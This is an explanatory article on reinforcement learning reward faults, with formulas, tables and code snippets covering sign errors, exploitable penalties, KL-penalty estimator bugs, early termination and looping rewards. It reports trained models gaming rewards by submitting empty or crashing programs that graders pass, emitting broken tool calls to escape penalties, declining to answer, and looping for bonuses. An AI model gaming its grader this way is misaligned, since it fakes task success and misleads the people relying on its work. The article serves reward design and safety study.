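# Degenerate outputs that outscore real work in reinforcement learning: sign errors, exploitable penalties and trivial submissions

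## What it means for a reward to favour a worthless output

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, the language models behind chat assistants and coding tools. It works only if good work scores higher than bad work. Occasionally, an empty answer, a program that exits at once or a page of filler scores higher than an honest attempt at the task. Training then makes these worthless outputs more frequent, and the average reward rises as if the system were improving.

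The system in training is called the policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a policy as a function that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one game, one walk across a simulated floor or one answer to a question. Rewards can arrive at many points in an episode. The return is their sum, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less, and training tries to raise the average return. For language models, the reward normally arrives once, for the complete answer, so reward and return are the same number.

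The grader is whatever computes the reward. It may be a set of unit tests that run a program and check its results, a fixed rule, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human judgements. Many graders add up several reward terms, such as one for correctness, one for format and one for length. Language-model training often also includes a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model.

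Most of this training uses algorithms of the policy-gradient family. The policy produces a batch of outputs, the grader scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline, typically the policy's own average. Outputs above the baseline become more likely and outputs below it less likely. In the simplest setting that Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse, the push on an output $y$ is

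$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the output, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Nothing in the expression refers to what the designer wanted. An empty answer that scores above the average gains probability for the same reason that a correct proof does.

The factor $\pi(y)$ gives some protection, because an output that the policy almost never produces is barely reinforced, however much the grader over-rewards it. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that wrong rewards on very improbable outputs barely change the result over a fixed stretch of training. But empty answers and early exits are short and easy to produce by chance, so the protection is probably weakest for these outputs, where it would be most useful.

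### The break-even probability

A degenerate output does none of the intended work. A genuine attempt tries to do the task, whether or not it succeeds. The reward favours the worthless output when

$$r(\text{degenerate output}) > \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\text{genuine attempt})\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many attempts. A perfect solution may still be the highest-scoring output of all while this condition holds, because the policy cannot yet produce perfect solutions on demand. The empty answer competes with the average attempt, failures included.

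Suppose that a success pays $a$, a failure costs $c$, and an empty answer pays $e$. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ when it tries, an attempt is worth $pa - (1-p)c$ on average. Trying beats the empty answer when that exceeds $e$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(a+c) > e + c$, and so

$$p > \frac{e+c}{a+c}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a success earns one point, a failure loses one and an empty answer scores zero, it is $(0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5$. If a failure loses three points instead, it rises to $3/4$. A policy that solves 60% of the tasks it attempts therefore gets a higher expected reward by attempting them under the first rule, but by submitting empty answers under the second.

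*TIAR* (2026) derives a threshold of 0.5 for TruthRL, a 2025 method that gives a language model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so declining scores better when $p$ is below 0.5. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) states such scoring rules in prompts to open language models, with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points for a wrong answer, and lists the implied thresholds as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8. It also uses a rule with no penalty, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.75 points. The threshold is again 0.75, because adding three points to every outcome of the three-point rule and dividing by four gives this rule, so penalising errors and rewarding abstention create the same incentive here.

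| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Empty answer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| +1 | −4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A designer who wants a medical question-answering system to stay silent unless it is 75% sure has good reason to set $c = 3$. But a high threshold is a fault when it exceeds the policy's success rate on tasks the designer wanted it to attempt, which is common early in training and on hard problems.

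Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a policy is right 20% of the time when it tries. Its attempts earn −0.6 on average, and if it leaves one answer in ten blank, its overall average is −0.54. A blank answer is 0.54 above that average and attempts as a group are 0.06 below it, so each policy-gradient update moves probability from trying to not trying. Correct attempts are 1.54 above the average, so they gain probability too. The outcome therefore depends on whether the policy learns faster to answer correctly or to leave answers blank. Leaving answers blank is usually easier to learn, because the same behaviour works on every question. Shang and colleagues prove a similar result in a simplified model, where a policy can stay near an output with a mediocre reward for an arbitrarily long time if that output starts out more probable than the best one.

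The formula shows which choice has the higher expected reward at a given $p$, but not where training will end up. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that trained separate TruthRL policies with the reward for declining set at −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, while correct and wrong answers stayed at +1 and −1. By the formula, the thresholds are 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the models ought to decline gradually more often as the reward rises. At −1 they answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where only questions with less than a one-in-twenty chance of success are worth declining, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly. Further increases changed little, and the policies ended up clustered together. The experiment was small, with one run for each value, but other groups have had similar trouble. *Abstention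 as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several papers report an "abstention trap" as an engineering obstacle.

### Three ways to get there

Three kinds of fault make the condition true. A sign error makes training maximise a quantity that it should minimise, or the reverse. Optimisers in most software libraries minimise, so the programmer has to put a minus sign in front of the reward, and may forget it:

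```
loss = reward(output)          # should be -reward(output)
optimiser.minimise(loss)
```

Flipping the sign of the reward reverses every payoff. If the intended rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for a wrong answer, then after the flip, trying beats leaving a blank only when the probability of being correct, $p$, is below 0.5, and a reliably wrong answer earns the maximum. In 2019, a code change at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward, and the resulting language model wrote only sexually explicit text.

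An exploitable term is a penalty that the policy can avoid without doing the task, or a bonus that it can collect without doing the task. Here the designer wants working programs with few errors in them:

```
penalty = count_errors(program)       # an empty program has none
reward = 5 * solves_task(program) - penalty
```

Suppose a solved task earns 5 points and each error loses 1. A policy that solves one task in ten and makes two errors per program scores $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ on average, while an empty file scores 0. At that error rate, the policy would have to solve more than 40% of its tasks to outscore the empty file. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a similar problem when its model learned to emit broken tool calls that escaped negative reward. Penalties like these can favour writing nothing, whereas bonuses can favour writing too much. If each line of reasoning earns a tenth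 of a point, a hundred lines of filler earn ten points.

In the third fault, the reward is sensible on paper but the grader accepts a trivial submission, meaning a degenerate output that it scores as a success:

```
failures = run_tests(program)         # a crash returns an empty list
reward = 1 if len(failures) == 0 else 0
```

A program that crashes before the first test has failed no tests, so it receives the full point. If the grader passes the empty output on a share $q$ of the tasks and treats it as an ordinary failure on the rest, the break-even formula gives a probability of exactly $q$, whatever the values of $a$ and $c$. For example, if a grader passes empty submissions on 30% of tasks, attempting the tasks scores higher than submitting nothing only when the policy can solve more than 30% of them. Some published benchmarks also pass empty work. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service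 agents, an agent that does nothing passes some of the tasks.

### The names, and what they cover

The wider problem is often called "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five research problems and defines it as a case where an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes closes its eyes. This example combines a degenerate output with an avoidable penalty.

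The term "specification gaming" spread through a list of examples that Victoria Krakovna introduced in her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She called it a "somewhat vague category" and meant it for clear hacks, not merely suboptimal solutions. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By then the list held around 60 cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-wrote, treats the two names as synonyms.

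Researchers disagree about whether a plain coding mistake belongs under either name. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a policy trained on the negative of the true reward. True performance falls, but they write that this is "arguably" not reward hacking, because the flipped reward was never a good stand-in for the goal. Their formal definition has two parts. The training reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training, and optimising it must leave the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. A fully flipped reward fails the first part because its correlation is −1.

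That definition does not separate bugs from deliberate designs, however. The crash bug above is as much a programming mistake as a missing minus sign, but if the untrained model seldom crashes, the buggy test score correlates well with real success, and a policy that learns to crash has hacked the reward by Laidlaw's standard. The same is true of a six-term reward in which one small term has the wrong sign. The definition rules out rewards that never looked reasonable on ordinary behaviour, however they came about. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), which plants faults in training code on purpose, draws a similar line. It reserves "reward hacking" for faults that add a perverse incentive, such as a step penalty that makes hovering near small treasures earn more reward than crossing the grid, and calls a badly chosen constant a "value-tuning bug"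 instead.

The broad usage covers any gap between the reward the designer intended and the reward the code computes. Amodei and colleagues open their discussion with a buffer overflow in the reward function that yields enormous scores, and argue that from the agent's point of view the bug is "simply how the environment works". Their wording includes objective functions "or their implementation". Krakovna and colleagues likewise include robots that exploit faults in a physics simulator, because they consider the designer's false assumption about the simulator a flaw in the specification.

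The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues is also broad. A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. For example, suppose a robot has three rooms to clean, each worth one point. Cleaning all three earns 3 and standing idle earns 0. If the sign is flipped, cleaning all three earns −3 and standing idle still earns 0, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders and the pair is hackable. The same paper proves that, over the set of all possible policies, practically any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable unless it is constant. Because the definition covers nearly every imperfect reward, it is little help in identifying the dangerous ones, and Laidlaw and colleagues give its strictness as a reason for wanting another definition.

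The narrow view is practical because it separates faults that need different fixes. Fixing a missing minus sign takes one character and shows little about how hard it is to write down a goal, whereas fixing the error penalty requires a new reward. Amodei and colleagues partly agree, listing "careful engineering" as a remedy for faults like the buffer overflow. But they reject the stronger claim that bad objectives only reflect incompetent designers, because the same few causes recur across unrelated systems. Dharna and colleagues also sort cases by remedy, into flawed reward signals and bugs in the training environment, and call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy".

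The broad usage is better for predicting what a policy will learn. The only reward in the update rule is the implemented one, so a policy rewarded for crashing will learn to crash whether that reward came from a typo or from careful design.

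## Theory: what a flipped sign does to the best policy

The reward for training a language model usually includes a grader's score and a KL penalty. A coding mistake can flip the sign of either or both, and the best policy may then produce anything from fluent abuse to strings of random words.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise articles with the reward

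$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of an output $y$, $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the current policy, and $\rho(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, which is usually the model before this training. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If training has doubled the probability of an output, the logarithm is 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the output loses about 0.35 points. If training has halved the probability, the output gains the same amount.

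Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The average penalty is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every output the same probability. So drift always incurs a penalty on average, even though the penalty term can raise the score of individual outputs.

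### The best policy with the correct signs

Training tries to maximise the average of $R$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out a short proof of where the maximum lies. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ puts both parts of the reward under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The numerators do not add up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution $\pi^*$:

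$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier and notes that it applies both to rewards from human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness.

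*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with $\rho$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. An output that is very improbable under the reference model stays improbable unless its score is high enough to compensate. This keeps the text fluent. In their story-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent.

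Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL term and rewarded positive sentiment, their model produced continuations containing "These These These sound flowed instantly". Some current software leaves the term out by default. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, for a library that trains language models, gives the term's weight, $\beta$, a default of 0. If a grader in such a set-up gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, flipping the reward makes all wrong answers, including blank pages and random strings, tie for the highest reward.

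### The four sign combinations

If the sign error affects only the score, the proof above still works with $-r$ in place of $r$, and the best policy is proportional to $\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. The reference model still keeps the text fluent, but the exponential now favours the worst content, which has the lowest $r$.

If the KL term has the wrong sign, training maximises

$$\pm\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

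where the sign in front of the score may be right or wrong. The average score is linear in $\pi$ and the KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two policies never does better than the better of the two. The maximum therefore lies at a corner, where the policy gives one output a probability of 1. At that corner the divergence equals $-\log\rho(y)$, and the objective becomes

$$\pm\,r(y) - \beta\log\rho(y)$$

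The best policy always produces the output for which this number is highest. The second term grows as the output becomes less probable under the reference model, so the highest-scoring output is usually gibberish.

Suppose only three replies are possible and $\beta = 0.5$. The reference model gives a kind reply with probability 0.5, a rude reply with probability 0.499 and gibberish with probability 0.001. The grader scores them 1, −1 and −0.5. With the correct signs, the weights $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$ are 3.69, 0.068 and 0.0004, so the kind reply has 98% of the total weight. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the best policy for each combination of signs.

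| Sign of the score | KL term | Kind | Rude | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Penalises drift | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| Flipped | Penalises drift | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.07% |
| Correct | Rewards drift | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipped | Rewards drift | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the correct score and a flipped KL term, the corner values are 1.35 for the kind reply, −0.65 for the rude one and 2.95 for gibberish. With both flipped, they are −0.65, 1.35 and 3.95.

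These last two results depend on $\beta$. If only the KL term has the wrong sign, the best policy writes gibberish when $\beta$ is above about 0.24 and is always kind below that. If both signs are wrong, the threshold is about 0.08. Real outputs are much longer, so the bonus for improbable text is far larger. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Ziegler and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 75 tokens. Because probabilities add up to 1, at least one string of 75 tokens has a probability no higher than $50{,}257^{-75}$, so its $-\log\rho$ is at least about 812. Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, so a flipped KL term would add at least 81 points for that string on news articles and 24 on Reddit posts. They also scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs, so ordinary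 differences in quality could not make up such a gap.

Training may not find the best policy. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the logarithm in the KL term is zero for every output, and the first updates depend only on the score. After that, the flipped KL term rewards any output whose probability has risen, which raises it further. In the three-reply example, noise-free gradient ascent with one adjustable weight per reply never reaches gibberish. It ends with a policy that always gives the kind reply if only the KL term is flipped, and always gives the rude one if both signs are flipped. Every policy that always gives the same reply is a local maximum, so training stays at whichever one it reaches.

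A language model has far more outputs, most of them incoherent, and its updates are noisy, so drift probably leads to gibberish much more often. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but they report no controlled comparison.

### How a wrong sign gets into the code

With a KL term, the loss has a second sign that a programmer can get wrong. *DeepTool* (2026) prints the loss for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several outputs to the same prompt. Its structure is:

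```
loss = -(score_term - beta * kl)
```

The outer minus turns the objective into a loss, and the inner minus makes the KL term a penalty. Leaving out the outer minus flips both signs, which gives the last row of the table. Changing the inner minus to a plus gives the third row. Multiplying out the brackets puts a plus in front of the KL term, so the same penalty needs a minus sign in a reward and a plus sign in a loss. A programmer who moves the term from one to the other has to change its sign. Both placements are common. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier training from human feedback with the PPO algorithm added the KL penalty to the reward, whereas GRPO popularised putting it in the loss.

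Experienced researchers make this kind of mistake in print. Ziegler and colleagues omit the minus sign from their reward model's loss. Minimising the loss as written would teach the reward model to give its lowest score to the option people chose. Their code must have been right, because people preferred the trained model's story continuations to those of the untrained model. Korbak and colleagues describe a filter that should remove curse words, but they define it as 1 for text that contains a curse and 0 for everything else, which would remove all the clean text instead.

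A penalty can also change sign when one part of a program stores it as a negative number and another part subtracts it. Ziegler and colleagues gave story continuations a fixed reward of −1 if they had no full stop in the required range. A programmer who wanted to add a similar penalty to a style score might write:

```
no_full_stop = -1.0
reward = style_score - no_full_stop    # adds a point
```

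An output without a full stop now gains a point where it should lose one, a difference of two points. By the formula for the best policy, this multiplies its odds relative to a properly punctuated output by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. The rest of the reward is correct, so the model would write good text without full stops.

Reversed preference labels flip the score before reinforcement learning begins. A reward model for pairs of outputs typically estimates the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ as

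$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If a data-loading script swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns, the scores that best fit the data are the negatives of the correct ones. The swap leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so it leads to the second row of the table, fluent text with the worst available content. Random labelling errors are less harmful because, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the preference for the better output is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and keeps its direction as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

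Two sign errors can partly cancel. Flipping the sign of all of $R$ reverses both the score and the KL term, and a second flip on the KL term alone makes it a penalty again. Only the score is then reversed, as in the 2019 OpenAI run that produced sexually explicit text.

### Subtracting the average

GRPO uses the mean reward of the outputs to the same prompt as its baseline, and subtracting it removes a constant offset. Suppose four outputs score 3, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 1, so the differences are 2, 0, 0 and −2. If a bug takes ten points from every output, the scores become −7, −9, −9 and −11, the mean falls to −9, and the differences are still 2, 0, 0 and −2. If the bug instead flips the sign, the scores become −3, −1, −1 and 1, the mean is −1, and the differences are −2, 0, 0 and 2, so training now reinforces the worst output most.

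Dividing by the standard deviation, as many implementations also do, does not undo a flipped sign, because the standard deviation is the same before and after the flip. In the formula for $\pi^*$, adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies every weight by $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are divided by $Z$. Flipping the sign instead replaces each output's exponential with its reciprocal, which does not cancel. So where each answer gets a single reward, a log full of negative rewards is not evidence of a sign error. A rising average is not evidence of a correct sign either, since the log may record the flipped reward.

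### How a KL penalty can pay out

Even when every sign in the code is correct, a KL penalty can turn into a bonus if the estimated divergence is negative. Computing the exact divergence would mean summing over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the model generates. The simplest estimate, called K1, takes $\log(\pi/\rho)$ for each token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that such estimates are noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence cannot.

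If the tokens come from the policy itself, the negative values average out. But the generation settings may draw them from some other distribution $q$. The average of K1 is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy. The policy can lower it further by giving less probability to tokens that the generator will pick anyway.

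Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, in the documentation for its TRL library, names top-k sampling as one cause. The generator then picks only among the $k$ most probable tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are four tokens, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If the policy flattens these to 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, the generator still picks each of the first two tokens half the time, so the text does not change. The true divergence is 0.47, but K1 is $\log(0.26/0.45) = -0.55$ for every token picked. Over 32 tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty adds about 1.8 points to the reward.

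Hugging Face's other example is a minimum length, which stops the generator from choosing the end-of-text token too early. The page describes a model that gives this token a very low probability, but by the formula, the policy gains reward by giving it a high one. Suppose the reference model gives the end token almost no probability and the policy gives it 90%. Until the text reaches the minimum length, the generator has to pick other tokens, which have about a tenth of the probability they had under the reference model, so K1 is about $\log 0.1 = -2.3$ for each token.

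According to the same page, exploiting such a bug can be "much easier" than learning the reward function. The page recommends turning off top-k sampling, the similar top-p setting and the minimum length during training.

Another estimate, K3, is $x - 1 - \log x$ with $x = \rho/\pi$, which is at least zero for every positive $x$. In the top-k example it gives a penalty of 0.18 per token, which has the right sign but is well below the true value of 0.47. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 stays non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence when the tokens are not sampled from $\pi$. Old samples cause the same mismatch, because the policy changes after it generates them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by weighting K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it.

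Training can collapse even when the estimate is non-negative. Shah and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, testing K1 and K3 each in the reward and in the loss. Subtracting K3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried, while subtracting K1 was stable. Training was also stable with K3 in the loss, but the resulting models did worse than those trained with K1 in the reward.

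K1 in the loss fails for a different reason. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating it gives a gradient of zero on average when the samples come from the current policy. The term looks like a penalty in the code but does not hold the policy near the reference model. They also analyse a family of estimates,

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\rho} + \lambda\left(\frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1\right)$$

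which are correct on average for every value of $\lambda$. K3 is the case $\lambda = 1$. When such an estimate is in the loss, the pull towards the reference model is proportional to $\lambda$. It follows that a programmer who types `1 - ratio` where the formula has `ratio - 1` sets $\lambda$ to −1, and training pushes the policy away from the reference model. The KL estimate in the log would still be right on average, so it would show the drift but not its cause.

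Using K1 in the loss with old samples can be harmful, because training can lower the loss just by making those samples less probable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows a run with this estimate in which the measured KL divergence fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control. In the same comparison, training stayed stable with a squared estimate, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log(\pi/\rho))^2$, which cannot be negative.

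## Theory: when penalties make quitting, looping or declining the best policy

Adding the same number to every reward does not change which policy is best when a language model gets one reward for each complete answer. It can when rewards arrive at every step, because longer episodes include the added number more times. A penalty per step favours ending the episode early (termination bias), while a bonus per step favours prolonging it (survival bias).

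Suppose a robot has to cross a room with an open stairwell. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the far side and loses 10 for falling down the stairs. Its route across takes 25 steps, so a crossing returns $10 - 25 = -15$. The stairwell is 2 steps away, so walking straight into it returns $-10 - 2 = -12$. The fall scores 3 points more than the crossing, so training favours the fall.

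Write $G$ for the goal bonus, $C$ for the crash penalty, $c$ for the cost per step, and $T_{\text{goal}}$ and $T_{\text{crash}}$ for the lengths of the two episodes. Crashing scores higher when $-C - c\,T_{\text{crash}} > G - c\,T_{\text{goal}}$, which rearranges to

$$c\,(T_{\text{goal}} - T_{\text{crash}}) > G + C$$

Here the left side is 23 and the right side is 20. The designer could fix the reward by raising the crash penalty above 13 or lowering the step cost below about 0.87. But these thresholds hold only if the robot always gets across. Suppose the route takes only 10 steps, so that a crossing returns 0, but failed attempts run until a 40-step time limit and return −40. By the break-even formula, trying beats falling only if the robot succeeds more than 70% of the time, which an untrained robot will not do.

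The table shows the original 25-step room with different rewards per step and a time limit of 200 steps.

| Reward per step | Cross the room (25 steps) | Fall (2 steps) | Wander (200 steps) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −15 | −12 | −200 | Fall |
| −0.5 | −2.5 | −11 | −100 | Cross |
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Cross |
| +0.1 | 12.5 | −9.8 | 20 | Wander |

Crossing is the best policy only when the reward per step is between about −0.87 and +0.06. Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, which makes each step's reward worth 1% less than the one before, 200 steps count as about 87 undiscounted steps, and 25 steps count as about 22.

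The same arithmetic applies to a language model whose reward includes a penalty for every token. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and each token subtracts 0.001. A correct 2,000-token solution then scores −1, while a five-token "I don't know" scores −0.005. If the penalty is 0.0002 per token instead, attempting the solution has the higher expected score only when its chance of being correct is above about 40%.

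A reward model can learn a harmful offset without any coding mistake. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers reward models that predict which of two stretches of behaviour a person will prefer by comparing the sums of their rewards. If both stretches have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step changes both sums equally and doesn't affect the prediction. An offset of −1 therefore fits the preference data as well as one of +0.1, and which one the network learns is arbitrary. The offset can do harm only if episodes vary in length.

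*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy for tasks of varying length. The designer extends each finished episode with steps in which nothing happens and fixes their reward at zero, which gives the learned rewards a reference point. The paper suggests that poor results without such steps may partly explain why so many researchers train on tasks of fixed length.

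### Imitation rewards that are always positive or always negative

In adversarial imitation learning, a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert rather than the policy, and the policy's reward is computed from $D$. One common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and another is $\log D$, which is never positive. Both increase with $D$, so they rank single steps in the same order.

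They can still favour different policies. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. A second policy goes back from the middle to the start once before continuing to the goal.

The discriminator's best estimate for each step, $D$, is the step's share of the expert's path divided by the sum of its shares of the two paths. The step from start to middle makes up half of each path, so its $D$ is 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's path and a quarter of the other, so its $D$ is $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$. The expert never goes back, so the backward step has a $D$ of 0. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and natural logarithms, the rewards for the three steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0.

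Write $r_1$ for the reward of the step to the middle and $r_2$ for that of the step into the goal. The expert's return is $r_1 + \gamma r_2$, and the looping policy's is $r_1 + \gamma^2 r_1 + \gamma^3 r_2$. The expert's path scores higher only if

$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the right side is about 0.02, and the actual ratio is 0.63. The expert's path returns 1.78 and the path with one loop returns 2.44. At these rewards, a policy that never reached the goal would collect about 34.8. The expert's path beats a single loop only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.73, where a reward ten steps away is discounted to about 4% of its value.

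The discriminator keeps learning during training, but this does little to correct the problem. As the policy loops more, steps into the goal make up a smaller share of its behaviour and look more typical of the expert, which raises their reward. But after $n$ loops that reward is only $\log(n+2)$, by the same calculation as above, while the step to the middle still earns $\log 2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, another loop would still increase the return until the policy had made about $10^{15}$ of them.

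The other reward, $\log D$, is negative at every step, even when the policy imitates the expert perfectly. If the discriminator cannot tell the policy from the expert, $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is −0.69 per step, so 100 undiscounted steps of perfect walking return −69. A robot that ends the episode by falling over after 5 steps gets a higher return, −23, even though each step has a $D$ of only 0.01 and a reward of −4.6.

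A reward that can be positive or negative is also unsafe. AIRL, another imitation method, uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is negative when $D < 1/2$. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy policy and gives most of its steps negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues write that policies therefore commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert, and they also measured this effect on simulated robots.

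These methods implicitly give a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. Zero is the worst value on offer when all other rewards are positive, and the best when all others are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues replace it with a learned reward, $r_{\text{end}}$, for an artificial state that the policy enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The final step is then worth

$$r_{\text{final}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{end}}$$

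The discriminator's input includes a marker for this state, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes also end there. In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator gives the end state a $D$ of 1/2 and the other rewards stay the same. Finishing is then worth about 69 points, and delaying it by two steps reduces the return by more than the loop adds, so the expert's path returns 69.7 and the path with one loop returns 69.0. Kostrikov and colleagues tried putting the formula directly into the training code, but found this much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the end state's value through repeated updates.

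### Progress bonuses that cancel out around a loop

Designers often add small rewards for progress when the main reward comes too late to guide learning. Suppose a robot in a three-room corridor earns 5 points whenever it moves one room closer to the exit. If it loses no points for moving back, it can step back and forth between two rooms and earn 5 points on every second step. In 1998, bonuses of this kind led a simulated bicycle to ride in loops, and in 2016 a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

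Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such guidance without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potentials of the three rooms are 0, 5 and 10 and there is no discounting, a step forward earns 5 and a step back loses 5, so a loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also prove that if the designer knows nothing else about the environment, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

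Adding up $F$ over an episode of $N$ steps shows why it works with discounting too. Each state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign as the state entered and once with a minus sign as the state left. With the discount factors included, these terms cancel exactly:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

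The intermediate states cancel out. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot affect the choice of policy, because the starting state is fixed before the policy acts. But the other term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the policy influences both.

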